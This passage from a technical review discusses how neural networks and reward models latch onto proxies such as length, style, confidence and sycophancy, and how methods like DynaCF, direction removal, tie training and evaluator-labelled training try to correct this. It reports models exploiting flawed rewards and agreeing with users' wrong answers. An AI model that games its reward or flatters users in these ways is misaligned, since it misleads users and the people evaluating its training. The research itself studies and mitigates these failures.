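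The SPARE method groups the examples in each class by the network's output after one or two epochs and samples more often from the smaller groups. It reached 91.6% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. The researchers also applied it to a subset of ImageNet with no planted proxy. The groups it found after eight epochs showed that the network was using green leaves to recognise insects and often mistook frogs for insects. Training with the new sampling raised accuracy on the frogs most affected from 80.8% to 92.3%. The order of learning helped to find a proxy that nobody had specified, although the researchers still had to look at the groups to identify it.

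#### Mislabelled examples

A network can also get an example wrong because the label is wrong. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, found that mislabelling 10% of examples was enough to impair methods that emphasise high-loss examples. The shares above put the Waterbirds error set at about 5.5% of the training images. If 10% of the labels were flipped at random and the first network's predictions stayed the same, about two-thirds of the new error set would be mislabelled images, so the second network would spend much of its training on wrong labels.

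Oh and colleagues select examples on which the network is uncertain instead of those it gets wrong. A clear image with the wrong label produces a confident prediction that disagrees with the label, so it has a high loss but low uncertainty. An image where the proxy and the target conflict should produce an uncertain prediction. Oh and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that wrong labels are overrepresented among high-loss examples but not among the most uncertain ones.

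Noise may not always be this damaging. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that emphasising high-loss examples still worked better than emphasising random ones when 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The paper's explanation is that the losses on mislabelled examples vary erratically, so training doesn't select the same ones in every epoch. But that method reselects examples throughout training, while Just Train Twice selects them once, and the images had no planted proxy.

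Preference data are probably about this noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time if every comparison had one right answer and their errors were independent.

Length causes another problem because it is a weak proxy. An early reward model that relied only on length would be wrong on 44.3% of WebGPT pairs. Counting each of those pairs twice would make the shorter answer the preferred one in 61% of the new data, so the second reward model would learn to prefer short answers. The early-mistake methods suit proxies that are right in nearly every example.

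### Correcting reward models

A more direct approach is to edit an answer and see whether the reward changes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this while the reward model is training. For each training pair, they use fixed rules to make versions of the preferred answer with less distinctive formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrasing, but the same content. If $m$ is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one and $m_k$ is the lead after edit $k$, the pair's sensitivity is

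$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| \;+\; \mu \times \text{share of edits that make } m_k < 0,$$

where $\mu$ sets how much a reversed preference counts. The pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is then the larger of $1-s$ and 0.1. If the edits change the lead by 0.3 on average and never reverse the preference, the pair has a weight of 0.7. This reduces the influence of pairs that the model is solving by their style.

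They tested Qwen3 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the better answer sometimes has the less attractive style. On the hard pairs, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy pairs hardly changed. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance.

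The correction's effect depended on when Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities. When they calculated them once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard pairs, worse than with no correction. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and recalculating them throughout training gave 50.0%.

This experiment comes closest, among those on correcting reward models, to comparing a forecast with a measurement made during training, and acting on the forecast made the model worse. But the forecast was crude, because it recorded how an untrained reward model happened to respond to each edit, not how easily the model could learn each style feature. Description length might forecast better, but nobody has used it to set the weights.

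#### Removing a direction

A developer can also correct a reward model after training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. To correct for length, they took correct answers to mathematics problems in concise and wordy versions and calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from the activation $h$ of every new answer before the model calculated its score:

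$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The oldest of the five models had the familiar preference for long answers. On a varied set of prompts, the correlation between its rewards and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers knew about the preference for length and had curated the training data to remove it, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

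They also picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Averaged over the five models, the correction reduced the size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a direction also reduced the reward models' penalty for expressing uncertainty. Before removal, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. But the best removal strength depended on the model. When answers came with a stated confidence level, full removal raised the correlation between the level a model preferred and the answer's correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model, and lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another.

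Targeting the likely hack did not work for sycophancy. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this but also had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list "low-complexity" biases, and sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles "high-complexity" ones. They divide the biases mainly by whether removing one direction works, so the division can't be used to predict that result, although they also support it with a separate analysis of the models' activations. The division does suggest that proxies a simple probe can detect are also easier to remove. If so, developers may be able to use simplicity to choose which repair to try, even where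 it doesn't help them predict the hack.

#### Training on ties

Another approach is to add pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the proxy, such as a short and a long version of the same explanation, and to label one as preferred at random. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives two reasons DPO otherwise learns proxies. If the preferred answers have more of a feature on average, training increases the weight on that feature from the first step. A feature can also gain weight because it correlates with the target features. Because the answers in the added pairs don't differ in quality, training on them only discourages reliance on the proxy.

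The first reason also makes a simple forecast possible. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same influence, so in a linear model the first change to a feature's weight is proportional to the average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected answers. A developer can calculate this difference from the data before training.

If $m$ is the difference in reward between the two answers in a tie, and each answer wins equally often, the average loss is

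$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss on a tie is lowest when the model has no preference, that is, when the difference $m$ is 0. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie therefore has no effect if the model is indifferent. Its effect is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a difference of 2 has about 7.6 times the effect of one with a difference of 0.2. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that picking the ties with the largest differences is the best choice for anyone who can see only the rewards. In their experiments, some of which used language models, this method reduced reliance on proxies about as much as randomly chosen ties did, but with fewer ties.

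Like DynaCF, this selection depends on what a model has already learned. Moya and colleagues first train a model on the original preferences, then use it to choose the ties. They also need a way to change the proxy without changing the answer's quality, which is easy for length but much harder for sycophancy.

### When another proxy takes over

All of these corrections could fail because real data contain many proxies, and a model that can no longer use one may rely more on another.

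In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that many methods for reducing an image classifier's reliance on one proxy increased its reliance on another. They tested the methods on UrbanCars, a dataset they made in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so did a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

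This happens because, among images with the wrong background, the second object is still right 95% of the time. A method that emphasises these images makes the background less useful but leaves the object as a very good predictor. Only 0.25% of the training images have both proxies wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested Just Train Twice and SPARE on UrbanCars. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both proxies were wrong.

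| Method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, error set from epoch 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, error set from epoch 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE, groups from epoch 2 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Just Train Twice did much better on one proxy and much worse on the other when it collected its error set one epoch later. SPARE largely avoided this trade-off. Yang and colleagues attribute this to SPARE finding more of the exceptions, so it didn't have to emphasise a small, unrepresentative group as heavily. Substitution is therefore a risk of partial corrections, but correction doesn't always cause it.

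Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reaches a similar conclusion for a simple linear model. Removing more of the proxies never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on other groups along the way. This assumes that the edits used to remove a proxy don't change the target. With noiseless data, accepting a single edit that does change it can make the model ignore the target altogether.

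#### Substitution in RLHF

Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar effect in RLHF. They argue that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reveal it, because training optimises the policy on its own answers. The table gives more results from their length-penalty experiments, comparing runs with no penalty to runs with the strongest one.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
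| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not change measurably. The penalty worked as intended, but it still left the policy more confident and less often correct.

They describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A short calculation suggests a simpler possibility. Suppose the reward gives length a weight of $g_1$ and confidence a weight of $g_2$, both features are normally distributed, and their correlation in the starting policy's answers is $\rho$. With both measured in standard deviations, the best policy under the KL penalty raises average confidence by

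$$\frac{g_2 + \rho\, g_1}{\beta}.$$

Taking length out of the reward changes this by $-\rho g_1/\beta$. If longer answers tend to contain more hedging, $\rho$ is negative and confidence rises. The change doesn't depend on $g_2$, so confidence could rise even if the reward model didn't reward it, because shorter answers leave out the hedges. The lost accuracy might also come directly from having less room to answer rather than from confidence. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under each of them the lost accuracy would be a side effect of the correction.

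The calculation also shows why tests on a fixed set of answers can miss the problem. The result depends on $\rho$, which describes the starting policy's answers, not the test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version. They keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test data the same, and construct four starting policies with different outcomes:

- The true reward rises and no other proxy changes.
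- The true reward rises, but another proxy changes as well.
- Another proxy changes and the true reward does not rise.
- The true reward falls without a change in any other proxy.

Any score calculated from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test answer.

A published correction for length shows the same gap in practice. It fits a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and length, then subtracts the curve from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*, with apparent success: across all prompts combined, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

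They then had each reward model choose the best of several answers to the same prompt. For three of the four state-of-the-art models, the correlation within a prompt was now negative and larger in magnitude than before the correction, so these models favoured short answers. On mathematics problems, it was positive for all five models and larger than before for the four state-of-the-art ones. A correlation over all prompts includes differences between prompts, such as some questions needing longer answers than others. A policy can't choose its prompts, so only differences between answers to the same prompt affect what it learns.

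#### Checking the policy's own answers

The same researchers offer a way to detect substitution. They prove that an evaluator can tell the four outcomes apart by also examining the answers of policies trained with and without the correction, provided the evaluator measures the true reward and tracks the other proxies. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but it still supports a practical recommendation to train briefly or pick the best of several answers, using at least two different starting policies, and to report length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness.

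None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with all of this evidence. Twelve reported a higher true reward on the policy's own answers but did not track the other proxies as required, and 13 did not measure the true reward on those answers.

Such a check can only detect changes in features that someone decided to track. A forecast of which proxy the model is likely to exploit next could help researchers choose those features. Beigi and colleagues' probe gave some warning of this kind, but only for loopholes the researchers already knew about.

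### Describing the flaw to the model

The methods described so far try to stop a model from learning the proxy. In Evaluation-Conditioned Training, Harris and colleagues instead tell the model how the feedback is flawed. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, and after training the prompt describes an ideal evaluator that the model never saw in training. They hope the model learns to adapt to whichever evaluator is described, so that it exploits the flaw only when the prompt describes an evaluator that has it.

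One experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, each labeled with its viewpoint. When the model was then asked for unbiased articles, 64.8% of its response pairs were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop seen without them. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, which may have influenced the scores.

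In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. After training with a label in the prompt that stated the evaluator's suggestibility, and with that label set to zero for the test, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, of which six learned to respond to the label and three remained sycophantic.

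Harris and colleagues motivate the method partly by the conjecture that the intended behaviour may be the simplest fit to imperfect feedback. If simplicity were enough, training without labels should also have produced that behaviour. In the first experiment, training without labels made the model much less even-handed, though none of the articles it learned from were even-handed.

The addition problems are a better test. If suggestibility was spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned the same reward on average as correcting it. The model without labels could have settled on checking the sum, which is easy for a model of this size, but it stayed about as sycophantic as it had been before training (47.4%). The starting model's habits could explain this at least as well as simplicity could. Harris and colleagues did not measure how simple either rule was for the model,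 or which one it learned first.
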